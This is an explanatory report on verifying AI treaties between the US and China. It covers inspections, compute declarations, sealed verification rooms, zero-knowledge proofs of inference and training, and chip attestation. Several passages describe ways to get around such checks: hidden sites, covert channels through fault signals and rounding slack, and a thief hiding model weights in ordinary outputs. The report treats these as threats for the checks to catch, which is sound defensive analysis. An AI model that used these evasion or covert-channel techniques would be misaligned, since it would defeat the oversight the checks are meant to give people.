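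Safety tests can expose the inspecting side as well. Harack (2026) points out in *AI Verification* that a test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may itself contain dangerous knowledge. A developer that knew the questions in advance could also train its model to pass. If one side had much better tests than the other, it would reveal something about them each time it used them on its rival's models.

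### How three designs combine the checks

Baker and colleagues start by having each side declare which large groups of AI chips it owns and what it uses them for. Inspectors then have to confirm that the declared work happened as described and obeyed the rules, that the declared chips weren't used for any other large job, and that there are no hidden sites.

A state that wants to cheat will exploit whichever of these four tasks inspectors do worst. Suppose inspectors have a 90 percent chance of catching a violation in three of them but only a 20 percent chance of finding a hidden site. A careful cheat will build a hidden site and have an 80 percent chance of getting away with it. A leader that had opened its training code to inspectors would then have exposed its best secrets for little benefit, because the rival's violation would be at the hidden site. It makes sense to agree on the checks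 at the top of the table, which reveal little, before debating those at the bottom, which reveal more.

The paper describes six ways to check compliance: security features inside the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, sensors that measure power and similar signals, whistleblower programs, staff interviews, and national intelligence. Ideally each could do all four tasks alone, so that the failure of one would not ruin the system. The three that rely mainly on people need the least new technology. But an engineer who knows whether the company broke the rules also knows how it trains its models, so the two sides would have to limit interviews to agreed questions. For whistleblowers, the paper describes a room where an employee reads the company's declarations on a computer while a representative of each side supervises without seeing the screen.

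The technical methods protect secrets mainly by limiting how much information comes out. In the strictest version, a computer examines everything and reports only whether the developer complied. Baker and colleagues warn that even a few kilobytes of output could contain an algorithm or a little training data, though a large model's weights would take terabytes.

How much an inspection can leak depends partly on the length of its answers. Five pages of text, enough to describe some valuable methods, take up about 15 kilobytes, or 120,000 bits. A yes-or-no answer is one bit. A spy who controlled one such answer a day would need more than 300 years to smuggle out the five pages, or about 80 if the text were compressed to a quarter of its size. The same spy could fit the uncompressed text into fifteen one-kilobyte reports. However, a single bit can be valuable if the inspectors choose the question.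 A rival might pay a lot for a yes-or-no answer about whether a training run uses reinforcement learning from the start, so the two sides have to agree on the questions as well as the length of the answers.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) treat inspectors' access and verification technology as substitutes. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras almost immediately. Chips that reliably report their own location would take at least two years to develop, but might make visits unnecessary. A leading power worried about exposing its know-how would presumably rather wait for the technology, but if it were more worried about its rival's next model, it might not want to wait.

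Their most useful idea for a leading power worried about exposure is to limit the connections between chips. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange large updates, but a model that answers customers in text can run on a few dozen or a few hundred chips and send out only short messages. The treaty could therefore divide a data center into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Inspectors would examine the network equipment and watch it with cameras. They wouldn't see any code, and the wiring would reveal little because the treaty would have prescribed it.

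The limits in this arrangement could be too tight for models that work with images or video, and new training methods that need less communication could make the limits useless. They also suit only sites where the developer is willing to forgo large training runs.

Harack and colleagues design for harder conditions, in which developers can spread training over many small sites and armed forces use the same chips for secret work. They propose a neutral data center that both sides build and guard. The developer's computers would produce cryptographic commitments to everything they ran. Later the developer would bring the actual files to the neutral center, where software would confirm that they matched the commitments, test them against the rules, and release only the test result.

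Harack argues that software is better than human inspectors because both sides can read every line of it beforehand and make sure it keeps only what it needs. Nobody can check an inspector's memory this way. But the neutral center would also hold both countries' most valuable files in one building. It would leak nothing on an ordinary day, but a successful break-in could harm the leader more than many years of clumsy visits.

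None of these designs is ready for use between two hostile great powers. Baker and colleagues think the security features of current AI chips are probably too weak, and estimate that replacing 4 million chips of one recent type would cost about $120 billion. Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify compliance with rules on what data centers compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends building a fully verifiable data center, which would at least show what parts work.

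### Managed access, step by step

No government has tried managed access at an AI data center under a treaty. The following procedure combines measures from Baker and colleagues with measures from Scher and Thiergart. The host is the state whose data center the inspectors visit.

1. The two sides agree on the question, the equipment and the form of the answer. In this example, inspectors want to know whether any training run at the site passed 10^26 operations without notice.
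2. The host declares how many chips of each type the site contains and lists their serial numbers. It keeps detailed records of what the chips did, but does not hand them over.
3. Before the visit, staff cover or remove anything unrelated to the question, as chemical plants may do under their treaty.
4. The inspectors bring instruments whose design both sides have studied. The host takes a few apart, chosen at random, to look for hidden transmitters.
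5. Escorts take the inspectors to racks that the inspectors choose at random, where they compare the chips' serial numbers with the list.
6. The inspectors install power sensors on the racks and cameras that would show anyone adding, removing or altering chips.
7. The host loads its records into a small, isolated group of computers. The inspectors supply these machines and guard them against tampering, while the host controls the room around them and blocks all wires and radio signals. Software repeats short samples of the declared training runs and checks whether the declared work accounts for the power used.
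8. The computers give a yes or a no. The host reads the message before it leaves the room and checks that nobody is carrying out a storage device.

The random choice in step 5 lets inspectors learn a lot from a short visit. If the host has secretly moved 1,000 of its 100,000 chips elsewhere, inspectors who check 300 chips have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. They see only 0.3 percent of the chips, but the host has to be ready to show them any rack in the building.

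Most of the remaining leaks involve people. Inspectors walking to a rack will see some of the wiring around it, and an expert may recognize a pattern. An unclear result is more dangerous. Inspectors would first ask for an explanation and then take more samples, but Baker and colleagues accept that inspectors might have to read the host's code as a last resort, which would defeat the purpose of the arrangement.

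Scher and Thiergart suggest a cheaper substitute for step 7. An inspector first reads the code while the chips do permitted work and records how their power use rises and falls. After that, the inspector checks only the power readings, returning to the code if the pattern changes. To limit leaks, the inspector could come from a neutral country or live on site with little contact with home.

The same inspection rule would probably expose some developers more than others. A developer that often changes its methods would have to open its code more often than one that rarely does, and each time the inspector would see what was new. If the leader changes its methods faster than its rivals, this is a clear case of the problem that critics of equal inspection describe.

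### Declaring large training runs

Daley's reference case is probably the simplest agreement that still covers training. The United States and China must each declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computing and let the other side monitor it. A jointly run technical office receives the records, compares them with lists of chips, and asks for managed access if something looks wrong. The agreement sets no cap on training and only gives each side warning of what the other is about to build. Daley thinks both might want this as long as neither expects a small lead to become permanent.

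The warning itself carries information. Most of the items in this table come from his account, which does not divide them between the two countries.

| | From one declaration | From a year of declarations |
|---|---|---|
| What China learns | A large American model is on the way, and how much computing its developer thinks it is worth | How often American developers train large models, how fast the runs are growing, and how the companies schedule their experiments |
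| What the United States learns | China has enough working chips for a run of this size | Where China is short of chips, how often its sites break down, how fast it could expand in a crisis, and perhaps which sites do military work |

In an invented example, American developers declare runs of 1.1, 1.2, 1.1 and 4 × 10^26 operations in one year. The first three models improve from one to the next, though they took almost the same amount of computing, so Chinese analysts can conclude that American methods are improving quickly. The jump in the fourth run suggests that its developer has found something that works better at a larger scale. The analysts still don't know what it is, but they have a reason to look for it.

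Rivals can learn something new from even a single compute total. In his December post on Anthropic's models, Kaplan wrote that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. Suppose a Chinese developer had estimated the training compute of one of these models at 3 × 10^26, and the true figure was 10^26. From the true figure, the developer would learn that Anthropic's methods were three times as efficient as it had thought, a difference of about seven months at the sixfold yearly rate of progress. It might then decide to use less of its compute on one huge run and more on experiments.

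That information would help a rival, but much less than the methods themselves would. Anthropic also disclosed it voluntarily, so it presumably did not consider it a vital secret. The two sides could hide most of it by having the technical office pass on only a range, such as "between 1 and 10 × 10^26", and keep the exact figure to itself.

A threshold based on computing power may also expose the follower first, so it does not automatically reveal more about the leader. If Chinese methods are three months behind, a Chinese developer needs about 1.3 × 10^26 operations to train a model that an American developer can train with 0.8 × 10^26. With a threshold of 10^26, only the Chinese company has to declare its run, even though the two models are equally good. In practice, though, a shortage of chips might keep Chinese runs below the threshold.

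### What a narrow target misses

Inspectors who know only a training run's total computation, such as 2 × 10^26 operations, can't tell whether the training data included instructions for making pathogens, whether the developer tested the model for dangerous behavior, or whether an army is using it. They also can't rule out smaller projects. Baker and colleagues limit their study to work that keeps thousands of advanced chips busy for months, and acknowledge that someone could do harm with less, for instance by running a few copies of an existing model.

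Better methods make the problem worse every year. If efficiency improves sixfold annually, a run of 10^26 operations next year will produce a model that would take 6 × 10^26 today. The threshold would have to fall sixfold a year to keep covering models of the same ability. The table uses the chips from the opening example and assumes that each run lasts 29 days.

| Year | Threshold for the same ability | Chips needed |
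|---|---|---|
| Now | 10^26 operations | 100,000 |
| In one year | 1.7 × 10^25 | 16,700 |
| In two years | 2.8 × 10^24 | 2,800 |

A site with 2,800 chips might fit in an ordinary office building, so it would be much easier to hide than one with 100,000. Power sensors at a large site could also miss a run on 2,800 chips, because its power draw might be smaller than their margin of error. As the threshold falls, developers have to declare more of their runs, including some of their experiments, so an agreement that began with a few harmless totals a year could end up producing a fairly detailed record of the leader's research.

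A fixed threshold avoids this but gradually stops covering dangerous models. It also misses some improvements from the start. Daley notes that a model can gain new abilities without another training run by using more computing to reason about each question. He therefore treats training compute as a reasonable warning sign for the near future and expects the parties to replace it later. Baker and colleagues similarly think that verification can cover the most advanced models for a while, which gives governments time to prepare defenses before the same abilities become cheap.

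### Daley's feedback loop

Limits on what inspectors can see may not last, because restricting access for fear of espionage leaves doubts that lead to demands for more access. Those demands renew the fear, and Daley considers this loop the central problem of AI verification.

Suppose American developers worry that hourly power readings reveal too much about their experiments, and persuade their government to insist on monthly averages. Under equal rules, American inspectors also get only monthly averages from China, which could hide a secret run of a few days. Senators who dislike the treaty point this out and demand surprise visits to Chinese data centers. But China would get the same right to visit American data centers, and its inspectors could learn far more there than from hourly readings.

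Under equal inspection, each restriction that protects a country's secrets also limits what it can learn about its rival. This tradeoff is hardest for the leader, which has more know-how to protect but also wants to be sure that the follower is not secretly catching up.

Better AI monitoring tools could make an agreement harder to reach. A program that can detect a forbidden training run in a set of power readings may also be able to work out a company's research schedule from them. The host has to consider what a rival could extract from stored data with the tools available in five years, as well as what it can extract today.

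Politicians can also exploit honest technical doubts. During the debate over a nuclear test ban, experts found that a country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large enough cavity, but nobody was sure how practical this was. Opponents of the ban assumed it would be easy, while supporters stressed the difficulty of digging such a cavity in secret. Daley expects similar arguments about hidden training runs, and warns of "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements".

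His main remedy is a property he calls filterability. An inspection system is filterable if it can separate the answer about compliance from everything else it picks up, and if the inspected state can check for itself what the system collected, kept and passed on. In the power-reading example, the hourly figures would go into a sealed device that reported only whether they matched the declared work. The device would delete the figures after a fixed time and give the host a record of every message it had sent. Before the treaty took effect, experts would try to extract secrets from a year of those messages, combined with satellite pictures, job advertisements and published research.

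Daley does not claim this would end the problem. Some leakage is unavoidable, no treaty can control what intelligence agencies infer from other sources, and nobody has shown that such a filter would withstand a determined state. He also wants the two sides to jointly test possible ways of cheating, using methods agreed in advance, before their positions harden. Scientists did something similar for the nuclear test ban, but it took them two decades.

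The loop is a plausible account of what could go wrong, but it doesn't always hold. The failure of the biological weapons protocol fits it fairly well. The INF Treaty does not, since the superpowers settled for less inspection than they had discussed and still signed. Filtering would probably help most with instruments and software, whose output experts can measure. It would do little once a human inspector has seen code they shouldn't have.

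### Agreements that a narrow target can support

A cap on the number of chips each country owns is the easiest of these limits to check without exposing know-how. Checking it requires only one of the four tasks that Baker and colleagues describe, the search for undeclared chips, because the cap doesn't restrict how owners use the declared ones. This would not expose the leader's training methods. The follower might still refuse, since a cap could make its chip shortage permanent.

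Requiring advance notice of large training runs is also realistic, at least for a few years. Inspectors would need chip counts, power readings and a way to check the developer's records without reading them. The leader would probably give away somewhat more than the follower, but mostly about the size and timing of its work. This is a small loss compared with revealing its most valuable methods, which could be worth months of progress, and reporting in ranges would reduce it further. The agreement would need a date for revising the threshold for a "large" run, because otherwise the threshold would slowly become meaningless.

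A ban on large training runs at particular sites could work with the limits on connections that Scher and Thiergart propose, again without access to code. It would suit data centers that only serve customers, but not a leader's main research sites, which its rival would most want to restrict.

Safety tests of finished models are harder. Inspectors can use fingerprints to check that they are testing the right model, and they do not need to know how the developer trained it. But the test has to run on equipment that neither government can break into, and no such equipment exists yet. A rival would also learn from the results what the model can do. The two sides could start with models that are already on sale, since less about them is still secret.

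Checking rules on how developers build their models, such as a ban on certain biological data or a requirement for particular safeguards during training, depends on the kind of inspection in the last row of the first table. Until a neutral data center or something like it exists, a person has to read the code, and the leader is right to expect to lose more than its rivals. Rules on AI in weapons are even further off. Harack and colleagues expect that even after five years of serious work, states will be able to verify them only to a limited extent.

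## What cryptographic attestation hides and what it still shows

The leader would have less to fear from inspections if a machine, rather than a person, read its training code. Lawfare, an American website on law and national security, has suggested that the United States and China could then check compliance with a treaty without revealing their secrets. This works only if the check reveals nothing except whether each country is complying.

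Nuclear inspectors faced this problem first. They needed to confirm that an object was a real warhead, but any measurement good enough to do that would also have revealed its design. One solution was to put a simple computer between the detector and the inspector. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, June 2026) describes two systems that did this. CIVET ran jointly developed software on hardware that both sides could examine, and showed inspectors only a pass or a fail. TRIS used custom hardware that could do only one kind of analysis of a radiation reading.

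In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to check a warhead without revealing its design, even to someone who reads the detectors. Suppose a genuine warhead adds 300 counts to one detector and 450 to another. The host secretly presets the first to 700 and the second to 550, so a genuine warhead brings both to 1,000. The inspector sees only the totals and learns nothing about the 300 or the 450. A fake would produce uneven totals. To stop the host from presetting the detectors to suit a fake, the host must prepare two sets, and the inspector randomly chooses which to use on the object and which on a warhead known to be real. This is a physical zero-knowledge proof. Physicists have tried it in the laboratory, but no treaty uses it.

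### A sealed room in the data center

Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes something similar for AI chips. Data centers are harder to check than warheads, because a warhead stays the same while a very large site may answer billions of requests a day. His system therefore records everything and checks a small sample.

The verifier first installs network taps, which copy the traffic on the cables into and out of each group of chips. The taps are too simple to interpret the traffic. They convert each stretch of it into a short code called a cryptographic commitment, and the verifier receives only these codes. The prover, here an American developer, keeps its own copy of the traffic, computes the same codes from it, and compares them with what the tap sent. The codes travel through a glass fiber that splits in two, so both sides see the same message.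 The prover also relays each message at a time it chooses, which removes anything a rigged tap might have hidden in the signal.

Days or months later, the verifier picks some of the codes at random and asks for a check. The prover can't substitute a more innocent record because it wouldn't match the original code.

The chosen records go into a sealed room on the prover's own site. The room might hold just three racks of equipment, with at least three computers that use different hardware and software: one that the prover trusts, one that the verifier trusts, and one from a third party. Each computer compares the records with the codes, repeats the original computation, and tests it against the treaty's rules. A message leaves the room only if the computers agree on it. The message either lists the codes that passed, which the verifier already had, or identifies the codes involved in a violation.

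A developer that keeps the rules therefore reveals almost nothing through the answers. Inspecting only a harmless target, such as chip counts, protects secrets in a different way. Cankaya doubts that totals of computing power are enough to catch secret AI development, so in his design machines examine the work itself and people see only the verdict. If the room is secure, a treaty could include rules on training data or on a model's uses, which people could otherwise check only by reading the leader's code.

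If the room is not secure, the leader could lose a great deal. Repeating even one answer requires the complete model weights, so every check puts the developer's main product in a room with a machine its rival built. Cankaya accepts that a little information may leak from the developer's ordinary servers, but he considers even a few bits leaking from the sealed room a potential problem.

It is hard to stop the verifier's computer from leaking a few bits by falsely reporting that it disagrees with the others, because the blocked answer is itself a signal. Cankaya counts this as one bit per fault, but it could be more, since which of 5,000 checks is spoiled could convey about 12 bits. If the two sides ran 5,000 checks a month and tolerated one unexplained fault among them, a spy would still need about 800 years to smuggle out five pages of notes. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree on a maximum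 fault rate and investigate if it is exceeded.

Those investigations are a bigger worry for the leader than the bits. A mismatch can come from a software bug or hardware error rather than cheating. Cankaya wants both sides to agree beforehand on a series of steps, each disclosing more than the last, to settle whether a mismatch was an error or a violation, but he leaves open what the steps should be. If the last step is a foreign expert reading the code, the room only delays the exposure of that code.

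### What 5,000 checks can catch

If a fraction p of the records is false and the verifier checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 0.1 percent of the records are false, the chance that 5,000 random checks find at least one false record is 1 − 0.999^5000, or about 99.3 percent. The table gives the chance for other cases.

| Records checked | 1% false | 0.1% false | 0.01% false |
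|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
| 5,000 | over 99.9% | 99.3% | 39% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% |

The number of checks a verifier needs does not depend on the size of the site, so a data center with a million chips needs no more than one with a thousand. This keeps the cost down and means that the verifier checks only a tiny share of a large developer's records.

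In the opening example's data center, 100 of the 100,000 chips do 0.1 percent of the work. Over 29 days, they would perform 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the treaty's threshold. The verifier would therefore very probably catch even a secret training run far too small to matter, as long as the run's traffic passed through the taps and a check could identify it.

Sampling is much worse at finding a single forbidden act. If one record in a million shows somebody using a model to design a pathogen, 5,000 random checks have only a 0.5 percent chance of finding it. Random checks therefore work well for rules about large amounts of computing, but a rule against a single use of this kind needs another method.

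### Repeating a computation exactly

The computers in the room have to reproduce the original result, and AI chips often seem unable to produce the same result twice. They round off as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order gives a slightly different total. If the verifier accepts near matches, a cheater can hide messages or extra work in those small differences.

These differences are mostly predictable. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran the same inputs repeatedly on several types of Nvidia chip. The results were identical to the last bit when the chip type, software, number format, division of the model among chips, and number of requests processed together all stayed the same. Only a few routines for compressed models behaved randomly. Of these conditions, only the number of requests changes from moment to moment,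 so a developer would have to record just one extra number for each step. An earlier method, which forced results to match however many requests the chip handled together, slowed the models by about 20 percent.

Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the chips' rounding on an ordinary processor. It reproduced every bit of a complete pass through a model with 4 billion parameters, so a verifier can check the prover's work without having the same chips.

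A rival who saw the exact results could also work out something about the developer's hardware and software, because the rounding errors depend on both. This does no harm in the sealed room, where the results stay inside, but the information would leak if the developer sent exact results to an outside laboratory for checking.

All of this concerns inference, the running of a finished model. Training is harder to record because thousands of chips exchange far more data than taps can easily copy. Cankaya suggests drawing the boundary around the whole training cluster or having the taps record only random samples of the internal traffic. Nobody yet knows whether taps on the faster links used in training would work at a reasonable cost.

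### Proofs that need no room

With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer's own computers would produce the evidence, and no machine built by a rival would handle the model. The main objection has been the amount of computation required. zkLLM, a system from 2024, takes 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters.

Sampling greatly reduces the computation needed. Each proof takes 803 seconds, so one chip can produce about 108 a day, and 5,000 proofs would keep 47 chips busy for a day. Cankaya estimates that a model a hundred times larger would need about ten times as much work per proof. The same number of proofs would then need about 470 chips, less than half a percent of a site with 100,000 chips.

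These proofs check a simplified version of the model that uses whole numbers, which differs slightly from the computation the chips performed. They hide the weights but usually require the developer to publish the model's design, such as the number and size of its layers. That design is some of the know-how the leader wants to protect.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) is designed to fix both problems. The system, released in November, lets a customer check that an answer came from the advertised model and not a cheaper substitute. It works with the arithmetic the chips actually use and is meant to hide the model's design as well as its weights, hidden instructions and private reasoning. However, a proof still reveals the model's rough dimensions, and Song has not yet finished the mathematical argument that the newest and fastest version leaks nothing else.

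Song lists what the system is allowed to reveal. Most of it is information AI companies already give customers: the visible answer, the length of the hidden reasoning, how much of the request the company had already processed, and the timing of the reply. The rest is the dates of model updates, upper limits on the model's size, the company's rules for refusing requests, and a public log of outages.

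A rival state can already get most of this information by becoming a customer. But it can't do that for a model that a developer uses only internally, so it would learn something new even from the dates of that model's updates.

Song also describes a less obvious leak. An honest developer might occasionally fail to produce a proof because a rounding error is slightly too large. These failures depend on the model's hidden internal values, so each one reveals something about them. If one answer in a million failed, someone who sent about a million requests could learn something real. Song therefore sets the tolerances wide enough that honest work should never fail, and found no false alarms in nearly four million test calculations. The guarantee holds only if the chips round as the developer declared, and a default setting in widely used software broke that condition in one test.

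At the standard setting, these tolerances would let a provider skip almost half of the computation undetected. Song chose this level to catch companies that substitute a whole model, and a treaty would need a stricter limit. Lowering the limit to 10 percent means a proof takes about 6.6 times the resources. Even then, the proof shows only that the developer holds a valid computation behind an answer. It doesn't show what the developer's other chips were doing at the time, so a treaty would still need chip counts or taps.

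Generating a complete proof for a model with 600 million parameters took 450 seconds on one chip, and checking it took 11 seconds on an ordinary processor. The largest models have more than a thousand times as many parameters. In a separate test, the checking program accepted the one honest proof and rejected all 13 attempts to cheat.

Developers could produce proofs much faster if they accepted less secrecy. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the developer commits to all the intermediate values of a computation. The verifier then follows one random path backward from the output to the input, checking the arithmetic at every step. Producing such a proof takes milliseconds instead of minutes. But the developer has to show the values along the path, which reveals part of the model.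 The test also reliably detects only the use of a substantially different model. The method might suit a model whose weights are already public, but it is a poor choice for the leader's best model.

### Proving how a developer trained a model

A treaty on AI development is mostly about training, but proofs of training are the least advanced. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang report the standard estimate that proving a whole training run would multiply its cost about 500,000 times. They think a different design could reduce the extra cost to between 2 and 10 percent.

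In this design, the developer commits to its data, its starting weights and the model's structure before training begins. During training it commits to selected intermediate results at every step, while taps record the traffic between machines. An auditor picks some steps at random. The developer repeats those steps on its own chips and proves, without showing the values, that they match the commitments. Most of the overhead comes from making the training exactly repeatable, which slowed a small test run by 1.6 to 8.2 percent.

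The developer publishes its commitments as training proceeds, so an observer could see how many steps the run had taken, how fast it was going, and when it stopped. This would reveal more than a single declaration of the run's size, but it would not reveal the methods.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a working prototype to take about three years. The first version would not cover reinforcement learning, training spread over several data centers, or models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each word. Many of the best models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2, are of this last kind, and reinforcement learning seems to account for much of the recent progress. By the time the prototype was ready, it might cover only part of what a treaty regulates.

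### Checks that depend on outside judgment

Counting a computation's operations is pure arithmetic, so a proof can in principle show the count and hide everything else about the computation. Compliance with safety rules is often harder to check. For example, judging whether a model gives dangerous advice about pathogens may require an expert's opinion or a laboratory experiment.

Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) proved in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* that no general method can keep such checks secret, even if both sides have plenty of time. In their example, a company wants to show that a secret molecule passes certain laboratory tests. Anyone who asks for a test has to submit the molecule, so a verifier can't confirm the results independently without learning what it is.

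If the expert or laboratory signs each answer cryptographically, the developer can prove that it holds the right signed answers without showing the questions. But the signer sees everything, so Washington and Beijing would both have to trust the same signer to see a model's dangerous outputs, report honestly, and keep the rest secret.

The result rules out a method that works for every possible check, but it doesn't show that any particular safety test must leak information. Still, it is a reason to expect cryptography to help much more with rules about the amount of computing than with rules about what a model can do.

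### What the verifier can still see

Even if every commitment and proof works perfectly, the verifier learns something from their number and timing. Suppose each code from a tap covers one megabyte of traffic. If the verifier receives 50 million codes on Monday and 20 million on Tuesday, it knows the site's traffic fell from 50 terabytes to 20. Perhaps the developer moved chips from serving customers to training a new model. The prover can delay messages to blur the timing within a day, but this won't hide a change that lasts for weeks. It could send meaningless traffic to keep the volume constant, but that would use extra bandwidth.

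Song left any running count of requests out of the system because one customer could use it to estimate how much business the company had with others. In Cankaya's system, the verifier gets such a count automatically.

The verifier also learns when part of the site has stopped working, because this leaves a gap in the codes. Daley cites recent research that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but he doesn't think it shows that leakage can be filtered for a whole treaty.

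Cryptographic attestation also still requires people on site. In Cankaya's plan, someone has to monitor everyone who enters the data center and what equipment they touch. The verifier installs its own sensors and guards its taps, and one side occasionally takes a component to a laboratory to check that it contains nothing extra. Inspectors would notice deliveries of new chips, construction work, and how many people were there at night. They could also use the number and position of the taps to tell how the developer had grouped its chips.

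The information that cryptographic attestation still shows does not include training methods, and like a chip count, it exposes the follower at least as much as the leader. If the cryptography works, inspections would still be a burden, but the leader would no longer bear most of it.

### The follower's distrust of the leader's chips

The simplest technical check is an attestation that the chip signs with a secret key the manufacturer built in. A verifier can check the signature almost instantly and learns little beyond the attested statement. But as Song points out, anyone who relies on the attestation has to trust the manufacturer's keys and software, and the chip's resistance to tampering.

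The leading manufacturer is Nvidia, an American company, so China would have reason to worry that the US government might get Nvidia to help forge statements from American data centers, and that American-designed chips in Chinese data centers might report more than the treaty allowed. Chinese officials already have such suspicions. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in its H20 chips, and Nvidia denied that there were any. A law requiring American chips to report their location would give Chinese officials more reason for concern.

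A treaty could require the same signed statements from both sides and still expose the follower more, because the leader designed the device that signs them. This is the opposite of the usual objection to equal inspection, which is that it exposes the leader more.

Building a chip that both sides trust would be slow, if it is possible at all. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that special verification chips would take six to ten years to design, make and install. Cankaya thinks researchers should give the idea a much lower priority. He notes that nuclear scientists tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits.

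His alternative is for each side to trust only its own machines, and only for simple tasks. In the sealed room, a small computer made by China could give instructions to a fast AI chip that China did not trust. The fast chip would receive the inputs of a computation but not the result the American developer had claimed, so it could produce a matching result only by doing the work. The small computer would then compare the two results. China would need to make a simple, secure circuit, which is much easier than matching Nvidia's best processors.

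Exact repetition creates a smaller problem for China. Independent researchers have worked out how Nvidia's chips round numbers, and Cankaya's program relied on that work. To check work done on Chinese chips as precisely, American inspectors would need similar details about those chips, which China would have to disclose or let outsiders measure.

### Protecting the leader's weights

Some of this equipment would be useful to the leader even without a treaty. A thief who controls a server can steal a model's weights by hiding them, a little at a time, in the answers the server sends to ordinary customers. Having the model generate a sample of those answers again can reveal the theft, because text containing hidden data differs slightly from what the model would normally have written.

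Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, tested such a check on models with between 3 and 30 billion parameters. On the largest, a thief who wanted to avoid detection could use less than 0.5 percent of the traffic's capacity for hidden data. In their example, this would lengthen a theft from about a day to more than 200 days, by which time the developer would probably have released a better model.

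The check does not stop leaks by other routes, such as a stolen backup. But it matters to a leader deciding whether to accept verification, because if the rival's hackers are a greater danger than its inspectors, repeating and comparing a developer's work could reduce the total leak, even after counting what the verifier learns.

### What exists so far

The methods are at very different stages, as the table shows. Where it describes a leak, it assumes that the method works as intended.

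| Method | What the verifier learns beyond compliance | Cost | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation by the chip | Very little | Low, on chips that have the feature | On sale, but dependent on trust in the manufacturer |
| Repeating work in a sealed room | Volume of traffic, outages, a few bits from faults | Cankaya's goal is under 10% of the price of the monitored hardware | Exact repetition tested in the laboratory; the room is a design |
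| Zero-knowledge proof of an answer | Timing, updates, outages, often the model's design | Minutes per answer for small models | Tested in the laboratory |
| Fast proof of an answer | Some of the model's internal values | Milliseconds per answer | Tested in the laboratory |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | Length, pace and interruptions of the run | An estimated 2–10% of the cost of training | Design |

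Engineers have started to put some of the parts together. Amodo, a hardware company, is building a pilot with network taps and repeated computations on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026). The same post describes a test site, run by the startup Lucid Computing with older H100 chips, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment. That team, not the company, has the final say over the tests, and it publishes both failures and successes.

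Even a successful pilot would leave a large gap in scale, because a rack holds at most a few dozen chips and a treaty would have to cover sites with a hundred thousand. Cankaya's paper is also a working draft, in which he asks security experts to look for mistakes. It leaves open basic questions such as how to install the verifier's machines securely and how to supply the sealed room with power.

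## What the leader gains by watching its rivals

Under equal inspection, the leader's inspectors also learn about the follower. The objection to equal inspection is based on what the follower's inspectors learn about the leader. The usual reply is that the leader's information is valuable in itself, because a leader that can't see what its rival is doing has to assume the worst and keep racing.

### How knowledge of a rival buys time

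Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a rule that shows why the leader gains from watching its rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. But according to Bauschard's (2026) summary in *The Race to What?*, he also said that developers in democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over Chinese projects. If they slow by more, China could pull ahead.

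To follow this rule, a leader has to know how big its lead is, and estimates differ. Raschka's comparison of released models put the lead at about three months in December 2026. Mahmood, an expert witness before a House committee in April, put it at about seven months, and the Institute for Progress (IFP) later put it at about eight. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) cites an October estimate from Bloomberg Intelligence that the top Chinese models were only about 3 percent behind on benchmark scores, down from 15 percent earlier in the year. None of these figures can fully account for models that Chinese developers have not released.

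Suppose, as an invented example, that the leader is equally likely to be 2, 6 or 10 months ahead. If it doesn't know which and refuses to risk losing its lead, it can slow down by only 2 months. If its inspectors could find out the true figure, it could slow down by that full amount, which is 6 months on average. It would then have an average of four extra months to test and repair its own models. If the other side's inspectors learned a tenth of the leader's new methods, each lead would shrink by about a tenth. The average slowdown would then be about 5.4 months, still 3.4 months more than if the leader didn't know the size of its lead.

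Real inspectors would not learn the exact length of the lead, because a count of chips doesn't translate directly into months. If they could tell only whether the lead was 2 months or something longer, the leader could slow down by 2 months in one case and 6 in the other two, or 4.2 on average after accounting for the leak. It would still gain about 2 months.

These months are of no use to a government that intends to go as fast as possible whatever it learns. Leavy (2026) argues in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that a country wins the AI race either by supplying the open models that everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first, and that Amodei's plan would make both harder for the United States. Anyone who agrees has little reason to find out how much the country's lead would allow it to slow down.

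But even a government that never slows down could use some of the information. IFP expected Chinese organizations to have widespread access to a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Claude Mythos by the end of 2026, which left the United States about four months to strengthen its defenses. A better estimate of that date would help the people who have to repair vulnerable software.

### The American case for watching China

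Jeannette Chu, the senior export control official at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, said in July 2026 of the planned talks between the US and Chinese governments that talking is "how we get visibility into where China is going" with AI, including its successes and failures. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that she described dialogue as self-preservation for the United States.

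Chu was defending conversations with Chinese officials, who decide what to say, so inspectors would presumably see more. But she also asked whether Americans wanted to cut themselves off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". That argument may persuade a skeptical senator, but it would also confirm a Chinese general's suspicion that inspectors are looking for weaknesses to exploit.

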